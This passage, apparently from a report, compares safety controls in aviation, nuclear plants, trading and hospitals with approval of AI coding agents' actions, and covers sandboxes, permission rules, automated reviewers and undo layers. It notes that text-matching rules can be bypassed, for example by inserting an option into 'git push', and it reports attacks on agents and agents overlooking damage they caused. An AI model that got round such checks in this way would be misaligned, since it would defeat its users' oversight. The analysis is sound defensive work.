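To check that 300 feet is high enough, Blajev and Curtis take an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute, twice the normal rate, with its engines idling. US rules allow the engines up to eight seconds to deliver the power for a climb. If the aircraft keeps descending at the same rate during that time, it loses

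(1,500 / 60) × 8 = 200 feet,

which leaves 100 feet.

The same numbers give a time margin. At 25 feet per second, the aircraft is 12 seconds from the ground at the 300-foot gate. The engines may need eight of those seconds, which leaves the crew four seconds to decide. At 500 feet, the crew would have 12. The calculation is pessimistic because the descent would slow as the engines gained power, and two other methods that Blajev and Curtis cite give height losses of about 100 feet or less. Even so, the lower gate reduces needless go-arounds but leaves the crew less time to react.

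Lowering the gate also makes success harder to measure. An approach that becomes stable at 400 feet in clear weather breaks the old rule but not the new one. Compliance would rise even if every pilot flew as before, so an airline would need to apply the same definition to flights from both periods.

### Callouts and alerts

At Porter Airlines, a Canadian carrier, the pilot monitoring the approach used to make a silent check at 500 feet and speak only to call for a go-around. Silence could mean that the pilot had checked and found nothing wrong, missed a problem, or seen one and hesitated to challenge the captain. In 2015 the airline began changing its procedures to require the monitoring pilot to say "stable" or name the deviation at both 500 and 100 feet. It also adopted a no-fault policy for go-arounds.

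*Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes*, a presentation by Gronlund, Porter's director of flight operations, reports that the airline's go-arounds rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights. This rate more than doubled, but it does not measure compliance. If Porter had the industry's 35 to 40 unstable approaches per 1,000 flights, one extra go-around per 1,000 would raise compliance by only two to three percentage points. Compliance may have risen by more if unstable approaches became rarer. Porter changed the callouts and the no-fault policy together, so the before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

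Blajev and Curtis thought automated alerts could be the most effective single way to improve go-around decisions. An alert gives both pilots the same information at the same time, so a junior pilot does not have to find the courage to raise it. One Airbus system, for example, compares the aircraft's energy with the remaining runway. It displays a "runway too short" warning from 400 feet and announces it aloud from 200 feet.

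Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) tested a digital assistant for stabilised approaches with several airline pilots in a research simulator and reported that it improved go-around compliance. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too short to show whether pilots would respond to the alert less as they got used to it. The alert is also only a warning, so a crew can land anyway.

### Crediting an operator in a nuclear plant

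Nuclear designers have to justify any claim that an operator's action will keep the plant safe in an accident. Making such a claim is called crediting the action, and a regulator can refuse the claim.

The test compares the time available for an action with the time required, and the difference is the time margin. Time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the point at which the action would be too late, and engineers calculate it from the physics of the plant. Time required covers noticing the problem, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and doing it.

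Three American documents apply this test at different stages. The standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times that designers must allow for operators to diagnose an event and respond. If the plant cannot wait that long, the designer cannot rely on the operator and has to provide automatic protection or change the design. NUREG-0711, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to reviewing human factors, covers the analysis of each task and its later validation with real crews in a simulator. NUREG-1852, published in 2007, covers manual actions during fires and distinguishes feasible actions, which fit into the time available, from reliable ones, which still fit after an allowance for slower crews, bad conditions and mistakes that need correcting.

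Suppose a leak is draining a tank that supplies a cooling pump. The pump will fail after 30 minutes, and an alarm sounds after two, so the time available is 28 minutes. In a trial, the crew needs:

- 4 minutes to diagnose the leak;
- 5 minutes to walk to the valve;
- 5 minutes to close it;
- 2 minutes to confirm that the leak has stopped.

The time required is 16 minutes and the margin is 12, so the action is feasible. But if the slowest crew needs five minutes more than this one, smoke adds four, and recovering from a wrong turn at the valves adds another four, the total is 29 minutes and the margin is minus one.

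The designer could install a valve that closes automatically, fit a larger tank, or put a switch in the control room, but telling operators to be quick would not count as a solution. The switch would remove the five-minute walk and raise the worst-case margin to four minutes.

Under the safety assessment principles of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, automatic systems should respond to fast-developing faults, and the plant should then need no human intervention for about 30 minutes.

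Simulator tests show why designers allow operators plenty of extra time. In the International HRA Empirical Study, a comparison of methods for predicting operator errors, 14 licensed crews dealt with a leaking steam generator in a simulator at Halden in Norway. In the easy version, 13 crews isolated the damaged generator in time. In the hard version, a broken steam pipe hid the usual signs of the leak, and only seven succeeded. A time limit based on the easy version would have been far too short for the hard one. An organisation that times approvers on routine commands could also set too short a limit, since a disguised deletion takes longer to understand than an ordinary one.

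Nuclear time limits do not apply directly to approval steps, because an agent, unlike a damaged plant, waits for an answer. The time margin still disappears when the work has a deadline or, as the queue calculation showed, when requests arrive faster than people can read them.

The rule about credit does carry over. If tests show that approvers cannot judge certain requests in the time they get, the organisation should stop counting their approval as protection and restrict what the agent can do. Hsu and colleagues' proposal for banks, which downgrades an agent if its approvers accept requests reflexively, follows much the same logic.

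### Citigroup's basket of shares

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm, and its *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through a series of controls. Some were warnings that the trader could dismiss, while others were hard blocks, like the hard stops in hospital prescribing software.

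| Control | Could the trader override it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Box with 711 warning messages | Yes, except for the hard blocks | The trader overrode the soft warnings |
| Hard limits on each order's value and number of shares | No | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Confirmation box with the remaining total | Yes | The trader clicked OK on about $196 billion |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | No | Stopped 7 orders worth $7 billion |
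| Automatic suspensions during trading | No; another desk could release the orders | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |

An algorithm had begun selling the shares in small portions scheduled across the whole day. It had sold $1.4 billion worth by the time the trader cancelled the orders 14 minutes later. Several European indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

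The warning box displayed only 18 of its 711 messages at a time, and the trader did not have to scroll through the rest. The box appeared at 08:56 and the algorithm started 40 seconds into that minute, so the trader cleared both boxes in 40 seconds at most. Reading all 711 messages at one per second would have taken almost 12 minutes. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) points out that the most useful warning, about the size of the whole basket, was at the bottom of the list. Even a trader who reached it would have learned only that the system could not find the total, because market data was missing.

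Too much information is only part of the explanation. The confirmation box was short and showed the correct total, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader still clicked OK. An earlier check may have falsely reassured the trader, who had looked at a field that normally shows the value of the basket. Because a data feed was down, the system used a price of −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000, close to the number the trader expected.

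A better confirmation might have asked the trader to enter the intended total again so that software could compare it with the calculated one. If the trader had typed "58 million", the software would have detected the mismatch without relying on anyone to notice it. The same design could work for an agent's payments or bulk deletions, where the user knows roughly how much money or how many files the task involves.

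Citigroup had earlier signs that its traders dismissed warnings. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that correctly described a problem with an order, causing a minor loss, and explained that traders often received it. Internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether overrides of soft limits in this system were appropriate. Organisations that let users dismiss an agent's prompts could check whether anyone monitors those dismissals.

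### Limits that are too high or too easy to change

The hard blocks stopped orders that the warnings had not, but only little more than half of the basket by value. The limit for a single order was $2 billion, so hundreds of smaller orders passed. A hard limit on the whole basket would have stopped them all. The New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. Citigroup added a $4 billion basket limit there 11 days after the error and cut the limit for a single order to $250 million.

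The new basket limit would still miss some serious mistakes. It would allow a basket of $3.9 billion, which is 67 times what the trader intended. Lowering the limit to $100 million would catch that mistake but would also block genuine large trades. A limit that lets an agent delete up to 1,000 files without approval has the same problem, because a limit high enough for ordinary work also allows a lot of damage.

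Limits also go out of date. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup staff raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error two years later. In another Citigroup system, traders made about 985 changes to a limit on order size in just over a year, including 31 increases, without the approval that the firm's rules required. The strength of an engineering control depends on the rule about who may change it. The Cursor user who turned off delete protection and later lost most of a project had the same problem on a smaller scale.

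Human monitors did not intervene before the trader cancelled the orders. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the replacement team did not escalate any of the 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff telephoned other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software had filtered out most of the relevant alerts, and that team's email arrived 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader had found the error while checking a separate risk report.

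Selling in small portions helped more, because it gave the trader time to discover the mistake before the rest of the shares were sold. An agent could likewise delete ten files and pause before deleting the next thousand. This would help with bulk actions but not with a single irreversible one, such as sending a confidential email.

One case cannot show how well dismissible warnings work in general. The regulators investigated this order because it got through, and their notices do not say how many errors traders caught after reading a warning. The case is better evidence about hard blocks, because the same mistaken order triggered both kinds of control within a minute and only the blocks stopped any of it.

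### What transfers to agent approvals

The decisions differ greatly in frequency. A pilot who makes 300 approaches a year would have 10 to 12 unstable ones at the industry rate, and a nuclear operator may never face a serious accident outside a simulator. A developer may see hundreds of permission prompts in a day. Fewer prompts should reduce habituation, but experience with the stabilised-approach gate suggests that this may not be enough. Pilots ignored that rule even though it seldom applied, apparently because they judged most of the approaches it prohibited to be safe. An organisation that sets a threshold for agents should therefore count how many actions the threshold stops and how many of those are harmless.

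Pilots and nuclear operators also rehearse emergencies in simulators and usually work with a colleague who can challenge them, while most people who approve agents' commands do neither. These approvers are unlikely to follow a vague instruction to "review carefully" more faithfully than professional crews follow a rule with exact heights and speeds. However, refusing an agent's command usually causes only some delay, whereas a go-around burns fuel, disrupts other traffic and adds danger. The thresholds for refusing a command can therefore be stricter than those for going around, provided that refusing does not count against the approver. Porter's no-fault policy would be simple to copy for this purpose.

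Time rules transfer less well because they depend on stable procedures. Closing a particular valve involves the same steps every time, so a designer can measure how long crews take. A request to run `python3 setup.py` may involve three lines of code or three thousand, so a single minimum review time would be too long for one and far too short for the other. Measured times make more sense for requests with a fixed form, such as a bank transfer or a standard database change. Those times also describe how people handle accidents and honest mistakes, but an attacker can make a request look quick to check.

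The most useful idea to borrow from aviation may be a threshold that a machine can verify. An airline can tell from recorded data whether a crew broke the rule, without deciding whether the landing was dangerous. A company could similarly require a backup less than a day old before an agent deletes files outside the project folder. Checking every approved deletion against that condition would take much less work than having experts judge thousands of old requests.

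However, software that can check the condition can also enforce it. Airlines leave the final choice to pilots partly because landing from a poor approach is sometimes safer than staying in the air, for instance with a fire on board. An agent about to delete files without a backup seldom has a comparable reason to proceed, and it can wait while someone makes the backup.

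## Checklists, double checks and hard stops in hospitals

Hospitals have tried rules and barriers against the same kinds of mistake, and researchers have tested some of them in randomised trials. Surgical teams work through checklists, nurses check each other's drug doses, and prescribing software either warns doctors about a dangerous drug combination or blocks the order. The counterparts in agent approvals are a checklist for the approver, a second approver, and the choice between prompting the approver and blocking the action.

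### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud during three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and later confirms that the sponge count is complete. The surgeon tells the team how much blood loss to expect.

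Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 patients afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

These gains are hard to trace to particular checklist items. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as checking the airway and giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, staff took all six steps for 94% of patients before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, no patient received all six in either period, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%.

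Better use of antibiotics plausibly explains the second hospital's improvement. The share of patients who received them correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The first hospital had little room to improve on the six steps. Its team briefings may have helped, but the researchers could not measure them. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). Results were similar whether or not an observer was in the room, but the teams knew about the study either way.

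A before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out that something else improved at the same time. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) addressed this problem in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* with a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the intervention, in random order. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart, so the specialties still waiting served as a comparison for those that had started. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 12.4%, or to 11.5% counting only operations with a complete checklist. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance.

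Only five specialties were randomised, too few to balance the groups well. Orthopaedic surgery made up 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% afterwards. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016), a review of 25 studies, criticises this imbalance and the exclusion of operations with incomplete checklists from the main result. Neither problem seems to explain the whole effect. It remained after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, health and urgency, and the unadjusted fall was only slightly smaller when the excluded operations were included.

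The published rates imply that when staff skipped some or all of the checklist, about 15% of operations had complications, well below the earlier rate of 19.9%. Perhaps partial use helped, or some of the improvement had another cause.

A much larger test came when Ontario began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

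| Study | Design | Patients or operations, before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Haugen and colleagues | Random order of adoption, 5 specialties | 2,212 and 3,083 | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |

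### Why the studies disagree

Surgical results tend to improve over time, which can make a checklist look more effective than it is when a study compares results before and after its introduction. The Ontario study also made this comparison, so the bias should have favored the checklist there too. The bias therefore explains less of this conflict than one might expect.

The choice of hospitals probably matters more. Each of the eight hospitals in the first study had a local project leader, support from management, training and a full-time data collector. Urbach and colleagues add that when thousands of hospitals adopt a checklist, some will improve by chance, and those results are more likely to be published. Their study covered nearly every hospital in the province that performs surgery.

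The Ontario study could have missed a small benefit but not a large one. The 95% interval for its odds ratio of death runs from 0.80 to 1.03, which rules out anything like the halving in the first study but not a reduction of up to a fifth. A study would need about 294,000 operations in each period, nearly three times what Ontario had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one observed, 6 deaths per 10,000 operations. Preventing that many deaths would still justify a checklist that costs little to introduce.

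Ontario's teams may also have completed the form without taking the steps on it. Hospitals reported compliance of at least 98% after June 2010. They usually relied on a coordinator, often a nurse, to judge whether the team had completed the checklist. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* covers an editorial on these results by the Harvard physician Lucian Leape. Even in the eight hospitals of the first study, where researchers were collecting data, staff took all six tracked steps for only 57% of patients. Ontario required no formal team training, and hospitals knew that the province would publish their figures.

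The Ontario study had no observers in the operating rooms, so its data cannot show whether the checklist didn't work or teams didn't really use it. Comparing complete with incomplete checklists doesn't resolve this, because a team may skip steps in an emergency, when the patient is more likely to die anyway. This could affect the results from a Dutch hospital, discussed by Urbach and colleagues, where deaths fell only among patients with complete checklists.

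*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024), a systematic review of 13 studies, includes more favourable evidence from Scotland, which introduced the checklist in all its acute hospitals. The Scottish study covered more than five million patients and found that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative reduction in surgical deaths. Death rates among non-surgical patients showed no similar improvement, so generally better hospital care is unlikely to explain the reduction. However, the checklist was part of a national safety programme, which may explain some of it.

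On balance, this evidence favours a checklist that comes with training and changes to how a team works. It gives much less support to a mandate that only requires people to report having used one.

### Second signatures on medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the patient receives them. The check is independent if the second nurse works from the original order without hearing the first nurse's answer. It is primed if the first nurse says, for example, "this is five milligrams of morphine" and the second checks whether that seems right.

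Nurses rarely do independent double checks, even when policy requires them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a systematic review, draws on a study by Westbrook and colleagues, who watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital required independent checks for 3,563 of those doses and gave nurses a flow chart explaining how to do them. Nurses double-checked 94% of these 3,563 doses, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent.

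For these doses, nurses made 72 errors per 100 with a double check and 71 per 100 without one, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

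Optional checks had better results. When nurses chose to double-check doses for which policy did not require it, they made 29 errors per 100 doses (416 doses in total), compared with 37 per 100 when they worked alone. Nearly all of these checks were also primed, so priming cannot fully explain why the compulsory checks achieved so little. A nurse who asks for help may have a specific doubt, so the colleague knows where to look. However, the comparison wasn't randomized, and nurses who asked for an optional check were more often inexperienced and less often doing two tasks at once.

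*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised simulation that tested truly independent checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs.

| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by an independent pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
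| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

If each nurse caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were unrelated, a pair would miss 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11%, and catch 89%. The actual pairs fell well short of this. Pairs of experienced nurses came close to the 86% predicted for them, but early-career nurses did no better in pairs than alone.

Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. The proposed explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when someone else shares the task. Keeping two people's answers separate therefore doesn't guarantee independent effort, because each knows the other will also check. An organisation that requires two approvers for an agent's payment should expect the same problem. It could measure the effect by giving some planted test requests to one approver and others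 to two.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found too little evidence that a second check reduces errors. Only one of its three good-quality studies linked double checks with significantly fewer errors. Staff may also not know the steps, or not follow them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation of giving opioids, participants identified or avoided a median of six of eight planted problems, but performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check.

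Some evidence favours fewer checks. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes research that followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital when compulsory double checks for high-risk medicines ended. Fatal medication errors are too rare for a group of that size to reveal a small change in risk. *Medical error in neonatal units* (2026), an Italian survey, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs detected errors more effectively than units that checked every drug. This fits the case for decision thresholds, but the units may have differed in other ways, including how willing staff were to report errors.

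### Prescribing alerts and why doctors override them

A prescribing alert is similar to an agent's permission prompt. The doctor enters an order, the software displays a warning, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites override rates above 90% and attributes some missed important alerts to habituation to false alarms. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that one Saudi hospital had 7,098 drug interaction alerts in a year and that doctors overrode 6,551 (92%).

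Like a 97% approval rate for agent commands, this figure does not show how many of the decisions were wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts and judged only 28 of them (7.3%) clinically relevant. If that share applied everywhere, a doctor who heeded every relevant alert and no others would override 92.7% of them, almost the same as the Saudi rate. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately chose medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode.

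Doctors can also override an alert while promising a precaution. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reason they gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose (27%). These promises are useful only if doctors keep them, and nobody can confirm that from an alert log alone. Similarly, when someone approves an AI agent's action and ticks "I will check the result afterwards", the tick is not evidence that the check took place.

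Alerts appear to have some effect. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and that most of those measuring patient outcomes also reported a benefit. This can be true even when clinicians override most alerts, because changing a few orders can matter if they are the dangerous ones. But Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, note that earlier studies of software meant to prevent drug interactions had reported only modest results, because clinicians seldom responded to the alerts.

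### The hard stop that delayed treatment

Another trial from the same research group tested something close to a hard stop, a barrier the user cannot click through, at two Philadelphia hospitals. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Under the existing policy, a pharmacist phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some still went ahead.

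The trial, described in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011), randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians either to this policy or to software that blocked orders for the second drug. The software displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get around the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular type of pneumonia.

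| | Near hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |
| Patients with a treatment delay or omission linked to the block | 4 | Not applicable |

The block changed prescribing far more than the phone call did. The comparison may overstate the difference, because a call that came after ten minutes could not have affected the control group's result. The block's effect also weakened after the first three months, although the groups still differed at the end. Even a block may become less effective if users learn to get around it or try again.

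Four patients in the group with the block did not get needed treatment on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and one critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive measure. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, none of them was harmed as a result. The university's review board nevertheless ended the trial early. Before the trial began, the board had been so sure of the block's benefit that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical.

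This is the clearest case of an engineering control creating a new danger. The block delayed or prevented needed treatment for about one in 13 of the 52 patients it affected. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed this harm, because nobody had established how many patients the block saved from bleeding. The trial's measure of success was also flawed, because if a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient needed, this would count as the desired response. A company can make the same mistake if it treats every agent action its sandbox blocks as an accident prevented.

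The wording of the message may have contributed. It told clinicians who needed the antibiotic urgently to phone the pharmacy, but it told those ordering warfarin only to stop the antibiotic, without saying what to do if the patient needed both. Two of the four patients were waiting for warfarin. A clearer exception might have helped them, though the trial did not test one.

Warnings can do harm too. The review of 69 studies mentions that surgical infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery. The hierarchy of controls does not account for the harm of stopping something necessary.

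For most coding agents, this harm is small. An agent that cannot delete a folder usually delays its user by a few minutes. But an agent restarting a failed payment system or restoring a hospital's patient records may need an unusual command quickly. A block on such systems needs an exception that a named person can grant at any hour, and someone should review the blocked actions often enough to notice a dangerous delay. The Philadelphia researchers found such delays through monthly monitoring.

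### What an approver's checklist should require

Part of the surgical checklist's benefit probably came from teamwork, since it made surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists introduce themselves and discuss the operation. A developer approving an agent's commands alone has no team to brief, but a procedure can still change what the developer does, just as hospitals began giving antibiotics in the operating room so that patients got them on time.

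When an agent requests permission to delete files, the checklist could use the re-entry check suggested for Citigroup's traders and also require the approver to enter the path they expect the command to delete before the screen shows it. The approver's answer would then be independent, as a double check requires, because they would not have seen the agent's answer first.

| What the approver must do | What enforces it | What counts as proof |
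|---|---|---|
| Enter the expected target before seeing the command | Software keeps approval locked until the entry matches the resolved path | The entry and the resolved path, stored together |
| Confirm that lost files are recoverable | Software refuses to proceed without a recent backup | The backup's time stamp and a successful test of restoring a file |
| Explain why the task needs the deletion | A second person, for actions with large possible losses | A sample of explanations, compared with the agent's record by someone outside the team |

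The first two items let software do the checking that needs no judgement. The explanation requires a person to judge whether the deletion serves the task, but an approver can paste the same sentence every time. It should therefore be required for only a few actions. Cognitive forcing experiments with AI advice do not establish that writing an explanation will improve the decision.

Someone outside the approver's team should check how well people use the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance when they judged themselves, while the observers in Sydney found that almost none of the required checks were independent. A company could combine occasional observation with seeded test requests, including some whose expected path looks right but whose purpose is wrong. It should also record which legitimate actions the checklist delays, for how long, and whether anyone abandons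 necessary work as a result.

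## Tests of sandboxes, permission rules and automated reviewers

Some technical barriers require more judgement than others. An operating system can block writes outside a folder without any information about what the user wanted. An automated reviewer has to infer whether the user wanted the action, as a human approver does. The reviewer is an engineering control from the user's point of view, but it can still be wrong.

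The table runs from the barrier that depends least on judgement to the one that depends most.

| Barrier | What happens when the agent acts | Where judgement remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The operating system refuses access outside set folders and websites | Setting the boundary; answering requests to go beyond it |
| Limited or expiring credentials | A server refuses anything the credential doesn't cover | Choosing what the credential covers and for how long |
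| Fixed rules | The harness compares the command with a list | Writing the list; answering any prompts it triggers |
| Staging and undo | The change waits in a separate layer until the user accepts it | Noticing a bad change before accepting it |
| Automated reviewer | A model reads the request and allows or blocks it | Every action it reviews |

Less judgement does not always mean more protection. A sandbox enforces its boundary just as strictly if someone drew it around the wrong folder.

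### Sandboxes and credentials

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that restricts file changes and network traffic. The operating system lets a command, and any program it starts, change files only in the working directory. Network traffic must pass through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which allows connections to approved sites and asks the user about new ones. Both limits are needed because an agent with an open network could send out any file it can read, and an agent with full file access could get around the network limits.

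Sandboxing reduces the number of prompts because commands inside the sandbox need no approval. Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts in its own use, but gives no figures on whether more or fewer harmful actions got through. In OpenAI's illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission.

Zhong and colleagues compared several products on the same 112 simple file tasks. Codex, which uses a sandbox by default, averaged 0.4 approval prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code, 1.3 for Copilot and 2.2 for Gemini. The products also differ in other ways, so the sandbox may not explain the whole difference. Real users may see more prompts, because the test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. Codex needed nearly twice as many tool calls as Claude Code, because it had to rerun commands that failed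 inside the sandbox.

A sandbox does not protect what is inside it. In 58% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks where Zhong and colleagues knew the location of the harm, it stayed inside the project folder, which a coding agent has to change to do its job. The other 42% reached files outside the project. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, the agent's file-editing tools and connections to outside services run directly on the user's machine.

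Credentials limit what an agent can do on other computers. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds only a restricted credential for the user's code repository. When the agent uploads code, a proxy outside the sandbox checks that the upload goes to the permitted branch, then attaches the real access token, so the agent never has the token and cannot leak it. Permission can also expire. Anthropic says that in auto mode, approval for a sandboxed command to reach a website lasts only for that command. It has not published figures on how many accidents its credential limits prevent.

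### Fixed rules and the user's intent

The harness enforces permission rules, so the model cannot override them. Anthropic contrasts them with instructions in a prompt, which influence only what the model tries to do. But most rules for shell commands match the command's wording, which is a poor guide to its effect. A rule that requires approval for commands beginning `git push` does not apply if the agent puts an option between the two words. Codex has 120 built-in rules in 4,700 lines of code, and Copilot has 122. Still, Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter checked the command's text but failed to detect its effect. Rules attached to a file path avoid this problem because they apply to any program that accesses the file.

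Even when a rule matches an action perfectly, the match does not show whether the user wanted the action. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 test runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient of a message or payment only in ordinary text, which the fixed list of allowed recipients did not take into account.

The monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger deals with part of this problem. Hossain and colleagues gave it the user's restriction, such as "summary totals only", and a record of which files the agent had made from which others. It labels each pending action "allowed", "violation" or "unknown" without further calls to a language model, so it works more like a detailed rule than an automated reviewer.

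The monitor detected the violation at 107 (89.2%) of the 120 checkpoints where the next action would break the restriction, missed it at seven and returned "unknown" at six. The researchers then used the monitor to block any action it labelled a violation or "unknown", with no person involved.

| | Gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A: attacked runs with an unauthorised effect | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 6 of 120 (5.0%) |
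| Agent B: attacked runs with an unauthorised effect | 58 of 120 (48.3%) | 7 of 120 (5.8%) |
| Agent A: harmless tasks completed | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Agent B: harmless tasks completed | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

When half the runs are attacks, the gate loses few harmless tasks (four in 120) compared with the unauthorised effects it prevents. If only 1 run in 1,000 were an attack and the rates for Agent A stayed the same, the gate would prevent about 38 unauthorised effects in 100,000 runs and lose about 3,300 harmless tasks, or nearly 90 per prevented effect. That could be acceptable for messages containing customer data but not for routine edits.

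Without the user's own restriction, the monitor detected 37.5% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%, and false alerts rose from about 4% to 12.5%. When part of the record of earlier steps was missing, detection of these violations fell to 63.8% and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%. Both agents used small models, and the tests came from 24 scripted scenarios, so the rates may differ in a real office with dozens of connected tools.

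### Undo

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds every change an agent makes in a separate layer. Only the user can apply those changes to the real files. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot. If an agent ran `rm -rf ~`, the home directory would disappear from the agent's view, but the real files would survive.

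The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code asked the user first in one task and let the damage happen in the other ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the task. For example, one deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original.

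The user could still recover the files in those three tasks, but only if they noticed the problem in the final review. That review is also an approval step, though a better one than a prompt for an unfamiliar command, because the user sees what changed. A missing file was easy to spot in the test projects, which had 10 to 41 lines of code, but a reviewer facing 300 changed files might overlook it.

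Undo also cannot recall an email or make an agent forget a password, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive paths. Even so, it averaged 0.4 prompts per task on the 112 simple tasks, and the agent completed 99% of the tasks.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with an automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Each action goes through these steps, and the first one that applies settles it:

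1. The harness checks deny, ask and allow rules. It suspends allow rules that would let the agent run almost any code, including the broad Python rules that many users have written.
2. File reads and edits inside the working directory go ahead, apart from edits to certain protected files.
3. The reviewer judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

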